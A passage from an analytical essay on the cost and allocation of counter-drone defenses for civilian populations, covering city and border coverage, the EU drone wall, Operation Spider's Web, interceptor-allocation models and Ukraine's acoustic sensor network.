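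Even modest harm from debris would matter, because a good defense shoots down many drones. Suppose that a shot-down drone does, on average, a tenth of the harm of one that gets through. If a defense stops 90 of 100 drones, the 10 that get through and the debris from the other 90 together do as much harm as 19 hits. The one-tenth is only an illustration, and the true figure must vary with the drone, the interceptor and the buildings below.

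Defenders can reduce the problem by shooting earlier. A drone flying at 180 km/h takes a little over three minutes to cover 10 km, so a defense that reaches 10 km past the last houses gives crews that long to bring it down over open ground. For an urban area as large as New York's, treated as a circle, the extra ring adds about 40 percent to the defended area, or 14 sites. The ring is cheap, at under $20 a year per resident. A small town gets most of the ring at no extra cost, because a site at its center already reaches about 6 km past the edge.

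But the land around a big city is rarely empty. Wreckage from drones aimed elsewhere would fall among the people who live there, and in a large attack some interceptions would still happen over the center.

### Power, water and food

The coverage curve measures how many people are safe from a drone hitting their home, but cities also depend on supplies from outside. UN DESA calls cities, towns and rural areas "fundamentally interdependent". By the 2015 figures, nearly all farmland lies in the 98.5 percent of land outside cities and towns. Cities also often get their electricity from far away, and water systems need it to run their pumps.

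According to the UN monitoring mission, Russia's intensified attacks on Ukraine's energy infrastructure in October 2026 disrupted electricity and, in some cities, water. The authorities then imposed scheduled outages across the whole country, so even a household in a city whose defenses had stopped every drone would have lost power.

A country that defends its cities therefore also needs to defend some places where hardly anybody lives. Power stations and waterworks suit point defense because they are compact, and a country has far fewer of them than villages. Transmission lines and farmland are as spread out as the rural population, so covering them would bring back the costs in the table's bottom rows. Spending on spare parts, stored food and backup generators is probably a better way to protect against their loss.

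### People who are somewhere else

Census maps show where people live, so the number of people a city's defenses would cover changes as people travel. The OECD found that about 21 percent of people in high-income countries live in commuting zones, which are places outside a city where at least 15 percent of workers travel into it. Commuters who live beyond the city's defenses would be protected at work but not at home, while someone who lives in town and works on a farm would lose protection during the working day. Holidays shift the numbers further. Fire Island, a strip of beach off New York, had 998 residents and 3,990 homes in the 2020 census.

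War moves people more, and for longer. UN DESA reports that nearly every city in Ukraine lost population between 2015 and 2025. Some of those people left the country, and others moved to places they thought were safer. A defense based on a peacetime census would have too many sites in the cities that lost people and too few in the places they moved to. Mobile equipment helps if someone keeps track of where people are. Phone records might make that possible, though a government collecting them in wartime raises other problems.

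### Whether most people is enough

One could conclude from the table that a country should stop at 80 percent. The United States would cover 265 million people for $96 billion a year, and the next $195 billion would do far more good if spent on thicker defenses for the same cities or on something other than drone defense. Karako's team at CSIS reasoned similarly when it called defending everything foolhardy.

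Concentrating defenses on large cities makes sense when the aim is to keep a country functioning. A government, an army and most of an economy can survive if the large cities do, and an enemy that hopes to force a surrender gains little from hitting farms. It also makes sense when the enemy has few drones or wants to hit particular targets inside the defended area.

The case for concentrating defenses in cities is weaker when the aim is to save as many lives as possible, because the attacker can respond by aiming elsewhere. Suppose defenses cover 80 percent of people and stop 90 percent of the drones that come within reach. If an attacker spreads 100 drones in proportion to population, 80 go to defended places and 8 of those get through. The other 20 all get through, which makes 28. If the attacker instead sends all 100 to undefended places, all 100 get through. Raising coverage to 95 percent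 cuts the number that get through to between 14 and 15 when the drones are spread by population, but it makes no difference when they are all sent to undefended places.

Low population density protects people much less from drones that can be steered to a building than from weapons that land more or less at random. In thinly settled areas, random weapons would mostly hit fields, but a steered drone can hit an occupied building in a village just as it can in a city. The usual argument that drones do less damage in these areas is therefore weaker now that precise drones have become cheap.

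Covering 80 percent of the population would not fulfill a promise to protect every citizen. It would leave out 66 million Americans, who would pay taxes for a defense that might make drones more likely to attack them. Extending the sites to reach them is harder because they live farther apart. A border defense avoids this problem because a drone brought down there reaches neither farms nor cities, regardless of how many people live in them.

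## Border defenses and launches from inside the country

Guarding a border looks cheaper than guarding the land behind it because a border grows more slowly than the area it encloses. A country that doubles in area and keeps its shape adds only about 41 percent to its border. A country with one hostile neighbor can save more by guarding only the border they share, as long as drones don't fly around it. CBO's radar fence took advantage of the border's slower growth, but it only had to detect threats, while a drone defense must also stop them.

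### What depth costs

Finland's border with Russia is about 1,300 km long, and German Chancellor Friedrich Merz said in November 2026 that protecting it needs special attention, according to Report.az's *NATO to strengthen air, anti-drone defenses on its eastern flank* (2026). One row of 65 sites, each with a reach of 10 km, would cover the border. At $26 million a year per site, the figure derived earlier from CBO's base defense, the row would cost $1.7 billion a year. But each drone would pass only one site, so if a site stops 30 percent of the drones that come within reach, the other 70 percent would get through.

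To let only 10 percent through, the defense needs each drone to pass six or seven sites in succession, because 0.7 multiplied by itself 6.5 times is about 0.1. In the honeycomb layout, a drone passes that many in 84 km. The line has become a belt, and its cost depends on length times depth:

sites = 1,300 km × 84 km / 260 km² = 420

| Defense | Sites | Yearly cost | Drones that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
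| Single row | 65 | $1.7 billion | 70% |
| Belt 84 km deep | 420 | $11 billion | 10% |
| Belt 168 km deep | 840 | $22 billion | 1% |
| All of Finland | 1,170 | $30 billion | Depends on the distance flown |

Each tenfold cut in the share of drones that get through a border belt requires another 84 km of depth, and a belt that stops 99 percent of drones costs over 70 percent as much as covering the whole country. In smaller countries, a shallower belt reaches that share of the cost. Lithuania has roughly 950 km of border with Belarus and the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, and an 84 km deep belt along it would have a larger area than Lithuania itself.

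The 30 percent figure is only illustrative, and the result is sensitive to it. If each site stopped 60 percent, Finland could cut leakage to 10 percent with a belt 33 km deep and about 160 sites. Better interceptors would therefore help a lot on a border. They would help people living beside it less, because a town 15 km inside Finland would have only one or two sites in front of it, however deep the belt was.

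The figures in the table also depend on the drones arriving spread out. If 100 crossed together on one path, they would meet the same six or seven sites, and each site could reach them for about five minutes. A crew that needs a minute per drone could engage five. Together the sites would manage about 33 engagements and 10 hits, so 90 drones would get through while the other 400 or so sites never fired. Shooters that can move to the crossing point, such as helicopters, avoid much of this waste, so border money is probably better spent on sensors than on rows of guns.

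### Europe's drone wall

After 19 Russian-made drones crossed into Poland in September 2025, European Union officials promised to speed up work on a "drone wall" along the eastern border. By the end of the month, companies that sell counter-drone equipment were competing for a place in the project, according to Höller (2025), *EU vows haste in ‘drone wall’ plan for eastern borders*.

On October 16 the European Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief presented a defense roadmap that included the European Drone Defence Initiative and Eastern Flank Watch. The drone initiative would detect, track and stop drones in several layers. Eastern Flank Watch would add surveillance, electronic warfare and other protection on the eastern borders. The target dates are the end of 2027 for the drone initiative and the end of 2028 for Eastern Flank Watch, according to Fakti's *Europe lags behind in drone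 development* (2026).

A week later, national leaders declined to back either project directly. Maślanka's *The European Council greenlights greater EU involvement in strengthening military capabilities* (2025), an analysis for the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw, attributes this to western and southern governments that did not want the EU involved in strengthening the eastern flank. France and Germany also argued that such projects would distract from the coalitions countries were forming to buy weapons together. Maślanka sympathizes with the eastern states but concedes that the Commission had described the projects vaguely and had no clear plan for extra funding. In June 2026 eastern governments were still asking for the drone defense to start, with EU money, according to Libertad Digital's *Los países del flanco Este de la UE piden activar la iniciativa* (2026).

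On September 28, 2026, the EU Council formally approved five joint defense projects, according to The Brussels Times' *EU member states unite on drones, missile defence, and seabed security* (2026). One is Eastern Flank Watch. Another, DECODER, covers drones and counter-drone technology and involves 26 member states. Each project is to get €60 million to start. Kyiv Independent's *EU ambassadors advance major defense projects plan, with Ukraine featuring prominently* (2026) gives estimated costs of €3.5 billion to €5.5 billion for DECODER and €60 billion to €100 billion by 2036 for Eastern Flank Watch. The start-up money is thus at most 0.1 percent of Eastern Flank Watch's estimated cost, and under the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Implementing Decision* (2026), putting a project on the list does not itself award EU funds. Governments can also borrow for drone defenses from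 a €150 billion EU loan scheme.

Spread over ten years, the full Eastern Flank Watch budget is about $7 billion to $11 billion a year for land, air, sea and cyber defenses in 15 participating countries. That is no more than the cost of the 84 km belt behind Finland's border alone. CBO's prices are for American equipment at military bases, so European governments' costs might be lower, but probably not by enough to defend the whole flank. DECODER's money will go to a network of technology hubs for testing and innovation. The hubs may develop better interceptors, but the money won't pay to deploy them along the border.

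Investment in counter-drone systems grew sixfold in 2025, but only a third of the programs will deliver by 2030, according to a confidential European Defence Agency report described in Euronews' *Only one in three EU counter-drone systems on track, report warns* (2026). The agency blames the delays on fragmented purchasing, limited compatibility between systems and an industry that can't expand quickly. It also warns that equipment may be obsolete before soldiers receive it.

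NATO has a separate scheme, the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative, which connects the sensors and weapons that allies already own. NATO expects it to reach a first counter-drone capability in 2027 (Adamowski 2026, *NATO to launch counter-drone eastern flank deterrence initiative next year*). In a four-day trial in Romania, engineers combined three radars from different manufacturers into one national air picture without modifying them (UA.News, *NATO develops eastern flank target-engagement data network*). Sharing radar data is a sensible place to start, since it lets a mobile shooter from one country engage a drone that another country's radar found.

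Data links can't make up for missing radars, however. Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, says the eastern flank is short of airborne radars that can detect low-flying drones from hundreds of kilometers away, and that there is also a large shortage of air-to-air missiles. Antena 3's *Suntem cam la limită*, a Romanian account of reporting by Politico, reports that allies have been reluctant to send more air defenses because their stocks are limited and they don't want to put national equipment under NATO command. By early December 2026, Europe had an approved plan, a data network in trials and a number of national purchases, but it had not built the wall.

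### Operation Spider's Web

Even a finished drone wall would guard only against drones that cross the border. On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian bomber bases with small drones launched inside Russia, near their targets. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation, called Spider's Web, used 117 drones. The SBU claimed hits on 41 aircraft at four bases: Belaya in Siberia, more than 4,000 km from the front; Olenya in the Arctic; and Dyagilevo and Ivanovo in central Russia.

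Other accounts put the damage lower. Russia's defense ministry acknowledged attacks in five regions, said its forces had repelled those in three, and admitted that several aircraft had caught fire in the other two. Two American officials told Reuters that the drones had hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10. Satellite images showed wrecked bombers at Belaya and Olenya, so the dispute is over how many aircraft were hit or destroyed. Even by the American estimate, short-range drones destroyed aircraft thousands of kilometers farther away than they could have flown from the front.

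Russia's border defenses had no chance to act because nothing crossed the border by air. A Shahed would take 28 minutes to fly through the 84 km belt described above. A small drone launched 5 km from its target and flying at 100 km/h arrives in three minutes, passing at most one or two sites, whose crews have had no warning. Only air defenses already beside the target work reliably against it. Protecting a whole population this way again requires sites a few kilometers apart, at a cost proportional to the area covered.

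To launch from inside a country, an attacker must first get the drones into position, which gives police, customs officers and intelligence services a chance to stop the attack before any drone takes off. Russia's services failed to stop the June 2025 attack, but they may have stopped other plots that never became public. That attack used 117 drones against a handful of airfields, far fewer than the hundreds Russia sends across Ukraine's borders and front line in a night. Against a state at war, a border defense is still useful for reducing the largest salvos, but it can't be the only defense.

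### Identifying drones in peacetime

Crews on a border next to a war have some reason to assume that an unknown object is hostile, but Poland's experience shows that the decision to fire is still hard. On November 20, 2026, three Russian cruise missiles came down on Polish territory. Fakti's *Poland to close its skies near Ukraine* (2026) reports that the military did not open fire because, according to its command, the situation did not meet all the conditions for doing so. A few days later, a drone entered Poland, and the commander authorized his forces to shoot it down. Defence24's *East Front News #122* (2026) reports that they held fire because the drone turned back east and because shooting could have endangered civilians.

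Poland had already loosened its rules by then. In October it stopped requiring pilots to see a target before firing and let them rely instead on a combination of data, including radar tracks, altitude, speed and information from allies, according to The Insider's *Польша объявила о создании бесполетной зоны вдоль восточной границы* (2026). The government now plans a no-fly zone reaching from a dozen to several dozen kilometers inland, starting around the turn of the year. One draft regulation would restrict flights around the clock and another only from 22:00 to 06:00, according to The Rio Times' *Poland’s Eastern Air Defence Zone Explained* (2026). If ordinary traffic stays out, an object inside the zone is much more likely to be hostile.

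No government could empty the sky over its whole territory that way for long. *The Drone Threat to America's Cities* (Stodder, 2026) cites federal figures showing that Americans have registered more than 837,000 drones, at least 12,500 of them in Los Angeles County. Stodder, who oversaw counter-drone policy at the Department of Homeland Security under President Obama, conservatively assumes that 150 registered drones are in the air over the county at any moment. If each flight lasts 20 minutes, there are about 5,400 flights in twelve hours. A system that wrongly flagged 1 percent of them would raise 54 false alarms a day, perhaps for years before a real attack. Firing at every alarm would soon do more harm than the threat, but after thousands of false alarms, crews might hesitate when a real attack came.

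Most American drones have to broadcast their identity and position by radio, but the signal doesn't carry far, and an attacker can leave it off. French security forces intercepted 90 drones during the 2024 Paris Olympics and arrested 85 pilots, most of them tourists who didn't know the rules. Protecting an event therefore seems to mean mostly dealing with harmless mistakes.

### Who may shoot, and who may jam

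In the United States, only the military may have the kind of interceptors Ukraine uses against Shaheds, according to Stodder. Police couldn't legally use jammers until Congress passed the SAFER SKIES Act in late 2025. Officers still needed training and certification from the Department of Justice, under regulations that were unfinished as of June 2026. Private owners of power plants or stadiums still may not use jammers.

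Military bases have more freedom to act against drones, but for years they had trouble using it. In December 2023, dozens of drones disrupted operations at Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia, and the Air Force moved its F-22 fighters, which help defend the country's airspace, somewhere else. Lushenko and Amoroso, two Army officers who work as strategists for the military's counter-drone task force, JIATF 401, give this example in their essay *How to Protect the United States Against Drones*. They report that newer guidance lets commanders engage drones beyond a base's fence line if the "totality of circumstances" justifies it. This might give some protection to homes near a base, but not to homes elsewhere.

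Jamming a drone can also put airliners at risk. A jammer drowns out the radio signals that a drone uses to take commands or find its position, and airliners also depend on radio and satellite navigation. Careless jamming near an airport could endanger far more people than the drone would. Lushenko and Amoroso say joint tests by the Pentagon and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found that newer counter-drone technologies pose no undue risk to passenger planes, provided that users coordinate properly. Coordination is easier at a base with a permanent arrangement than in a suburb where a drone is three minutes away. Someone has to agree on permissions, frequencies and cleared airspace for each place in advance, so legal preparation spreads across the country about as slowly as equipment does.

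### The American argument over priorities

In a December 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, Theodore Bunzel and Tom Donilon, a former U.S. national security adviser, called for a "comprehensive drone defense" of the United States. They wanted Congress to set up a small commission that would report within 12 months, the Pentagon to buy cheaper counter-drone systems in months instead of years, and the government to tighten control of the airspace.

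Lushenko and Amoroso replied in 2026. They think the government understands the threat well enough to act, so waiting for another study would waste time. They also argue that new hardware achieves little unless agencies share data and a common command system, for which the Pentagon awarded an $87 million contract in March 2026. They speak for themselves, not for the task force, but admit a vested interest in its success.

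Their objection to the commission is weaker than it looks, because the Pentagon could have bought equipment while a commission worked. Their argument about coordination is stronger, because many agencies share responsibility for American airspace. The task force's results so far are harder to judge. Early purchases through its new equipment marketplace came to nearly $13 million, less than a fifth of CBO's estimate for fully equipping one base, but the Pentagon has spent billions on counter-drone systems through other channels.

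The disagreement that matters most for population defense is whether protection should be comprehensive. Lushenko and Amoroso call it "both impossible and cost prohibitive" to equip every government building, stadium and piece of critical infrastructure with the best systems. They would rank sites by how critical they are and how likely an attack is, and ask the owners of the other sites to harden them, hide them from above and plan for drones. This applies the defended asset list at home. They compare drones to cars, which terrorists have also used as weapons. Governments never tried to secure every road, and relied on licenses, traffic laws and barriers around vulnerable sites.

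The comparison works for hobbyists, smugglers and the occasional terrorist. Licensing and identification rules separate out the people who follow them, and those who remain may be few enough for the police to handle. The comparison is much less reassuring about an attacker with thousands of drones, who would ignore the rules and could work out the same priorities from the outside. Bunzel and Donilon's word describes what defending against such an attack would require, but at CBO's prices the two officers are right that nobody is about to pay for it.

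## Dividing interceptors among places an attacker can choose between

Even if a country paid to cover its whole territory, each place would have only some defense, and an attacker could send all its drones to one city. The defense there would have to deal with the whole salvo alone. Because nobody knows in advance which city the attacker will choose, every city needs enough interceptors for the worst case.

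### 200 drones and 100 cities

Suppose 200 drones attack one city and each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of a hit. The crews fire one interceptor at each drone, see which drones are still flying, and fire again at those. The first round uses 200 interceptors and leaves about 40 drones. The second uses 40 and leaves 8, and the third uses 8 and leaves one or two. Shooting down all 200 drones takes 200 / 0.8, or 250, interceptors on average. A city that held exactly 250 would run out too early in nearly half of such attacks, but 270 would be enough more than 99 percent of the time.

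If drones arrive so close together that crews must fire all their interceptors at once, with no time to check for hits between rounds, they should spread the interceptors as evenly as possible across the drones. Hong (2026), in *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats*, proves that no other assignment lets fewer drones through on average. By Hong's formula, 250 interceptors spread evenly over 200 drones would let about 32 through, compared with about 73 if each interceptor went to a drone picked at random. Without a network to coordinate their targets, crews would need about 200 more interceptors to match the even spread. Even with that spread, getting the average below one drone in a single salvo would take almost 700 interceptors.

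Even spreading also works well when crews have time to look between rounds. *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that it is the best policy when all the drones are equally hard to hit. When some are harder, even spreading takes at most a fixed number of extra rounds to clear them all, as long as firing capacity grows at least in proportion to the number of drones. So crews at one city lose little by not knowing which drones are harder to hit.

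Dividing interceptors between cities is much harder. Suppose the country has 100 cities and its interceptors can't move from one to another. Defending every city to the same standard against 200 drones takes 25,000 interceptors, or 125 for every drone. If the attacker sends all the drones to one city, 99 percent of the interceptors will be in the wrong place. At Patriot prices, 25,000 interceptors would cost $100 billion to $125 billion, while 200 Shaheds would cost about as much as two Patriot interceptors. Even if each interceptor cost a tenth as much as the drone it shot down, the defender would pay 12.5 times as much as the attacker.

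The defender keeps the 24,750 interceptors it didn't fire. If it can refill the attacked city's stock before the next salvo, each later salvo uses up only another 250. The penalty is therefore mostly one very large purchase, followed by the cost of storing and guarding the stock and replacing it as it ages.

A government might buy just 250 interceptors and divide them among the cities, two or three to each. This defense would stop about 174 of 200 drones if the attacker sent two to each city, but only two if the attacker sent them all to one city.

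### Sharing interceptors between cities

Cities can share interceptors that travel. How far an interceptor can go to help depends on its speed and on how early the warning comes:

reach = speed × warning time

With half an hour's warning, helicopters or interceptor drones flying from the 15 bases described earlier could reach all of Ukraine. If the 100 cities were in a country of that size, 3,750 interceptors, 250 at each base, could replace 25,000 divided among the cities. An hour's warning would double the reach, so four bases and 1,000 interceptors would be enough. The number of interceptors needed falls with the square of the warning time, so a country with few radars and many cities should probably buy radars before more interceptors.

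Useful warning time starts when defenders know where the drones are going, which can be well after radar first detects them. A drone 125 km away may still be able to reach several cities, and a reserve that leaves early may fly to the wrong one. The reserve also needs enough crews or launchers to fire 250 interceptors in the minutes it has. Mobility helps very little against short-range drones. With three minutes' warning, a 250 km/h interceptor can fly only 12.5 km, so the reserve would have to already be in the city under attack.

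Fixed weapons can defend one another's sites if their ranges overlap. If the distance between neighboring sites equals their engagement radius, each site can also defend its six nearest neighbors. Seven sites can then fire in defense of any one of them, so each needs about 36 interceptors instead of 250, or 3,600 for 100 sites. This layout takes three times as many sites as the minimum honeycomb. It also works less well at a country's borders, which drones from abroad reach first. A site on a straight border has only four close neighbors, so 180 interceptors could defend it, and about 56 of the 200 drones would get through. Guns with a 5 km range can overlap within a city, but they can't defend the next city 50 km away.

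### Defending some places fully and others not at all

A defender with too few interceptors can also use preferential defense, which means defending some places fully and others not at all, without letting the attacker know which. Matheson (1966) worked out the best way to do this for a simple case in *Preferential Strategies*, a report for the U.S. Air Force. In that case, each interceptor always stops one attacking weapon, and a place is lost if a single weapon gets through. Each side knows how many weapons the other has, but not how the other has divided them.

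One of Matheson's examples has 480 places, 600 attacking weapons and 600 interceptors. The defender should leave 140 places undefended, give one interceptor each to another 140, two each to another 140, and three each to the last 60. The attacker can then expect to destroy no more than 175 places.

The bound holds because 140 places have no interceptors, 140 have one and 140 have two. The first weapon sent to a place succeeds only if the place has no interceptors, the second makes a difference only if it has exactly one, and the third only if it has exactly two. Each of these weapons has a 140/480 chance of making a difference, and a fourth has a smaller chance. No weapon can therefore add more than 140/480 of a place to the expected losses, so 600 weapons can add at most 600 × 140/480 = 175. If the defender had divided its interceptors as evenly as possible, with one at 360 places and two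 at the other 120, its expected losses could have been 225.

The advantage depends on secrecy. An attacker who learned the list could destroy 340 places, compared with 300 if it knew the details of an even division. Secrecy may be feasible for missile silos on closed land, but a city's residents can see whether there is a battery in the park. Even for silos, though, a RAND report proves that giving each one the same defense is optimal under certain conditions.

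Matheson's result is hard to apply to people because it assumes that one weapon destroys a place. That is roughly true of a nuclear warhead and a town, but a drone hits one building, and the tenth drone does about as much harm as the first. Suppose a country has an average of two interceptors per town. If ten drones attack a town picked at random, the interceptors stop two on average, whether every town has two interceptors or half of the towns have four and the rest have none. If only two drones attack, the even division stops both, while the uneven one stops one on average. When harm adds up drone by drone, preferential defense is never better than an even division and is sometimes worse. It still makes sense for things that fail all at once, such as a power station.

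Choosing by lottery which towns go unprotected would be fairer in one respect. Every town would have the same chance of protection, whereas the method behind the defended asset list leaves out the same villages every time.

### If every city comes under attack at once

The concentration penalty comes from interceptors that sit idle in cities the attacker does not attack, so it shrinks as the attacker strikes more cities at once. The table assumes 25,000 interceptors, 250 in each of 100 cities, and 200 drones against each city attacked.

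| Cities attacked at once | Drones needed | Interceptors bought per drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 125 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 12.5 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 1.25 |

In the last row every local stock is in use, and the defender needs no more interceptors per drone than it would for a single city. A country worried only about an attack on all its cities at once could do without mobile reserves. But very few attackers have to strike every city at the same time. Even one that wanted to harm everyone could attack the cities on different nights, and the defender would then depend on refilling or moving its stocks between attacks.

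### When the attacker knows the plan

Missile planners studied these problems for decades, and A. Ross Eckler and Stefan Burr surveyed the early work in a 1972 monograph. Some of that work assumes the attacker knows where all the interceptors are. The best-known solution is named after its inventors, Prim and Read. Karr analyzed it in detail in *Nationwide Defense Against Nuclear Weapons* (1981), written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that works for the Pentagon.

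In Karr's model, the defenders assign interceptors to places in advance and never move them. Weapons arrive at a place one after another. For each one, the defenders must decide how many interceptors to fire without knowing how many more weapons will follow. One weapon that gets through destroys the place.

The defenders start by choosing N, the number of weapons an attacker must commit to be certain of destroying the place. They then fire the most interceptors at the first weapon and fewer at each later one, so that all N weapons have the same 1-in-N chance of being the one that destroys the place. If a single interceptor misses with probability q, the i-th weapon should meet this many interceptors:

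log(N − i + 1) / log(1/q)

With interceptors that hit 80 percent of the time and N = 10, the first weapon meets 1.4 interceptors, the fifth meets 1.1 and the tenth meets none, for a total of 9.4. Real crews have to fire whole interceptors, and Burr, Falk and Karr (1985) covered that case in *Integer Prim-Read Solutions to a Class of Target Defense Problems*. They also looked for the fewest interceptors that would keep the expected damage per attacking weapon under a chosen limit.

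Karr doesn't expect a country to be able to defend everything, so N also depends on which places it leaves undefended. He argues that defending some places is useful because it makes the attacker use up weapons on them. A defended place must therefore offer the attacker at least as much value per weapon as the most valuable undefended one. Otherwise the attacker will go elsewhere and the defender will have wasted its interceptors. Karr calls this requirement the target defense principle, and it limits N to the value of the defended place divided by the value of the most valuable undefended place.

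Suppose a place's value is its population. If the largest undefended town has 50,000 people, a city of one million should have an N of at most 20, which takes about 26 interceptors. If the country also defends every town down to 5,000 people, the city's limit rises to 200, which takes about 540 interceptors. Protecting smaller towns makes it worthwhile to defend big cities more heavily too, because it leaves the attacker with worse alternatives.

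By this principle, defending only the cities saves nobody from drones if the attacker will accept any victims and there are enough undefended places to absorb its drones. A nuclear warhead can kill a whole city or a whole village, so an attacker would use far more warheads on the city. But a drone does about the same harm in either place, so an attacker gains more per drone by attacking an undefended village than a defended city, and N can't go above 1. Real attackers usually prefer some places to others, and to that extent defending the preferred places still helps.

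In 2007 the political scientist Robert Powell modeled a government that divides a limited budget among sites that terrorists might attack. In his basic model, the government should first spend on the site where an attack would do the most expected harm, until the expected harm there falls to the level of the second-worst site. It should then spend on both until they fall to the level of the third, and so on.

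Suppose successful attacks on three sites would do 100, 60 and 30 units of harm, and each unit of money spent on a site lowers the chance of success there by one percentage point. The first 40 units of money all go to the first site, which brings its expected harm down to 60. Another 80, split between the first two sites, bring both down to 30. The third site gets nothing until the government has spent 120, because the terrorists would not choose it before then. If the three sites were equally valuable, the government should spend equally on all of them from the start. Drone attacks on people are closer to this case.

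Powell also considered spending that protects every site, such as border defense, intelligence and operations against terrorists. An attacker can't avoid this kind of protection by choosing another site. This is the strongest theoretical argument for the border belts discussed earlier, though it doesn't apply to drones launched inside the country.

### A game for defending a city

Most recent research on drone swarms begins after someone has chosen what to defend. Pandey and Muniraj (2026), in *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty*, simulate a team of drones defending a single zone. The team stops 85.6 percent of the attackers when its sensors are unreliable and 99.9 percent when they are perfect. Palmas (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, trains software to aim four fixed weapons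 that guard three zones against 50 drones, in an area 200 meters across. These studies are less useful for understanding attacks on a whole country, because in both of them the drones attack the defended place however strong its defense is.

In *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks*, Mutzari, Deb and colleagues (2025) model the attack as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a plan first and the attacker responds by choosing where to attack. The plan sets the probability that each neighborhood has a defending drone. The attacker knows these probabilities but not where the defenders are on the day.

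Random placement matters when there are too few drones to defend every neighborhood. With two defending drones and three neighborhoods, any fixed placement leaves the same neighborhood undefended every day. If the defender picks one of the three possible pairs of neighborhoods at random each day, each neighborhood is defended two days out of three on average.

One program divides defenders among the neighborhoods of a whole city. It represents the city as a network of points taken from street maps and groups the points into neighborhoods. It then works out how a single attacker and a single defender would fare in each neighborhood, and uses the results to decide how often each neighborhood should have a defender. An attacking drone can strike several times before its battery or payload runs out, so catching it after its first strike still prevents further damage.

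The researchers tested the program on 80 cities, giving each point in the network a random value. They compared it with a simple rule that places defenders in proportion to value and sends them to head off the nearest attacker. The program's expected losses were on average 2.84 times lower. It took about 15 times as long to run, but never more than 3.5 hours. In another test on six cities, using ratings from seven security experts, the improvement averaged 34 percent. In one of those cities, the simple rule did better until the researchers reran the program with a finer approximation.

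In the study's model of a city of more than two million people, adding defenders reduced losses among the most valuable places. Losses in the next tier fell less consistently, and Mutzari and colleagues suggest that the attacker was switching to those places because they were less protected.

The model's simplifications mostly favor the defender. A defending drone always destroys an attacker it meets, and the attackers can't see the defenders or change their routes. But the attacker knows the defender's probabilities exactly, which the researchers justify as a cautious assumption because a weaker attacker would do no more damage than the model predicts. The defenders usually learn where an attacker is only after its first strike, so the program is better at limiting an attack than at preventing it.

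The main tests are also small, with four defenders against four attackers and eight neighborhoods for every defender, so at least seven out of eight neighborhoods are unguarded at any moment. The experts also rated most residential areas much lower than government buildings and utilities, so the 34 percent does not measure lives saved. A country would have to solve the same problem again to divide its defenders among cities, and politics would limit its choices. Mutzari and colleagues note that city officials need to be seen to spread protection fairly, even when some places matter more.

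### Evidence that attackers switch

The best-known evidence on target substitution comes from terrorism. In 1993 the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler published a study of quarterly counts of international terrorist incidents from 1968 to 1988. Their statistical model related the number of each kind of attack to the recent numbers of every kind, to see whether one kind rose as another fell. They then estimated how the numbers changed after governments introduced particular policies.

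One of those policies was installing metal detectors in American airports, beginning in January 1973. Hijackings fell, but other kinds of hostage-taking and assassinations rose. Strengthening American embassies likewise reduced attacks on the buildings, but assassinations of officials outside them increased.

The study can't fully separate the effects of the policies from those of other changes at the time. The United States and Cuba, for example, signed an agreement against hijacking in February 1973, a month after the detectors arrived. Terrorist groups of the 1970s also had far fewer people and weapons than a state that launches hundreds of drones a night. The effect probably has the same direction for drones but may differ in size.

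Even a small amount of switching would matter. Suppose an attacker would have sent 100 drones to a city whose defense stops 90 percent. If it diverts a share s of them to undefended towns, the share that gets through overall is:

s + (1 − s) × 0.1

If the attacker doesn't switch targets, 10 drones get through. If it diverts a fifth of its drones, 28 get through, and if it diverts half, 55 do. With half diverted, improving the city's defense from 90 to 99 percent would stop only four or five more drones.

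### From Sentinel to Safeguard

In the late 1960s the United States had to choose between protecting people and protecting weapons. *Damage Limiting* (1964), a study for the Pentagon, had already looked for the best mix of civil defense, missile defense and bomber defense against a Soviet attack. In September 1967 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced Sentinel, a thin missile defense for the whole country. He justified it mainly as a defense against the few missiles China might soon have, because he thought the Soviet Union could overwhelm any defense of American cities by building more missiles.

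Army engineers began looking for sites near big cities, and many residents objected to having nuclear-armed interceptors in their suburbs. President Nixon took office in January 1969 and ordered a review. In March he replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which used much of the same equipment but would first protect Minuteman missile silos in Montana and North Dakota. Nixon said that even the heaviest defense of cities his administration had considered could not prevent catastrophic losses in an all-out Soviet attack. He kept a light defense of the population as a later aim. Only the North Dakota site became operational, in 1975, and the Army shut it down within months.

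The same interceptors were worth more at the silos because the 1,000 U.S. Minuteman missiles there were meant to convince Soviet leaders that a first strike would bring devastating retaliation. If a defense saved only 100 silos, the surviving missiles could still destroy many Soviet cities. A Soviet planner would have to expect that, so the defense could succeed even if it lost 90 percent of the silos. Silos also suited preferential defense because it didn't matter which 100 survived. Each was a hardened structure that one accurate warhead could destroy, much like the places in Matheson's model.

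A defense that saved only 100 of 1,000 towns would fail the people in the other 900, and the survivors could not make up for those lost. Each life saved counts the same however many others are lost, so a partial defense is still worth having. But the defense is not complete until everyone is protected, and getting closer to that requires a separate stock of interceptors for every place that can't borrow from its neighbors.

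## Ukraine's attempt to defend a whole country

Ukraine can't keep a separate stock of interceptors in every town, so it has built a defense with sensors that cover the whole country and shooters that are mostly mobile. Russia launched about 55,000 one-way attack drones at Ukraine in 2025, or about 150 a day, according to a British defense ministry count reported in Ukrinform's *British intelligence* (2026).

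### Listening for drones

Detection starts with microphones. Defense One's *Ukraine's cheap sensors are helping troops fight off waves of Russian drones* (2024) describes Sky Fortress, a network of almost 10,000 acoustic sensors, developed by two Ukrainians, that pick up the noise of drone engines. Computers combine the sensors' reports and send the results to soldiers' tablets, and gun crews need only a few hours of training, according to SOFX's *Ukraine's Innovative Sky Fortress System Successfully Counters Russian Drones*. In one attack the defenders stopped 80 of 84 drones.

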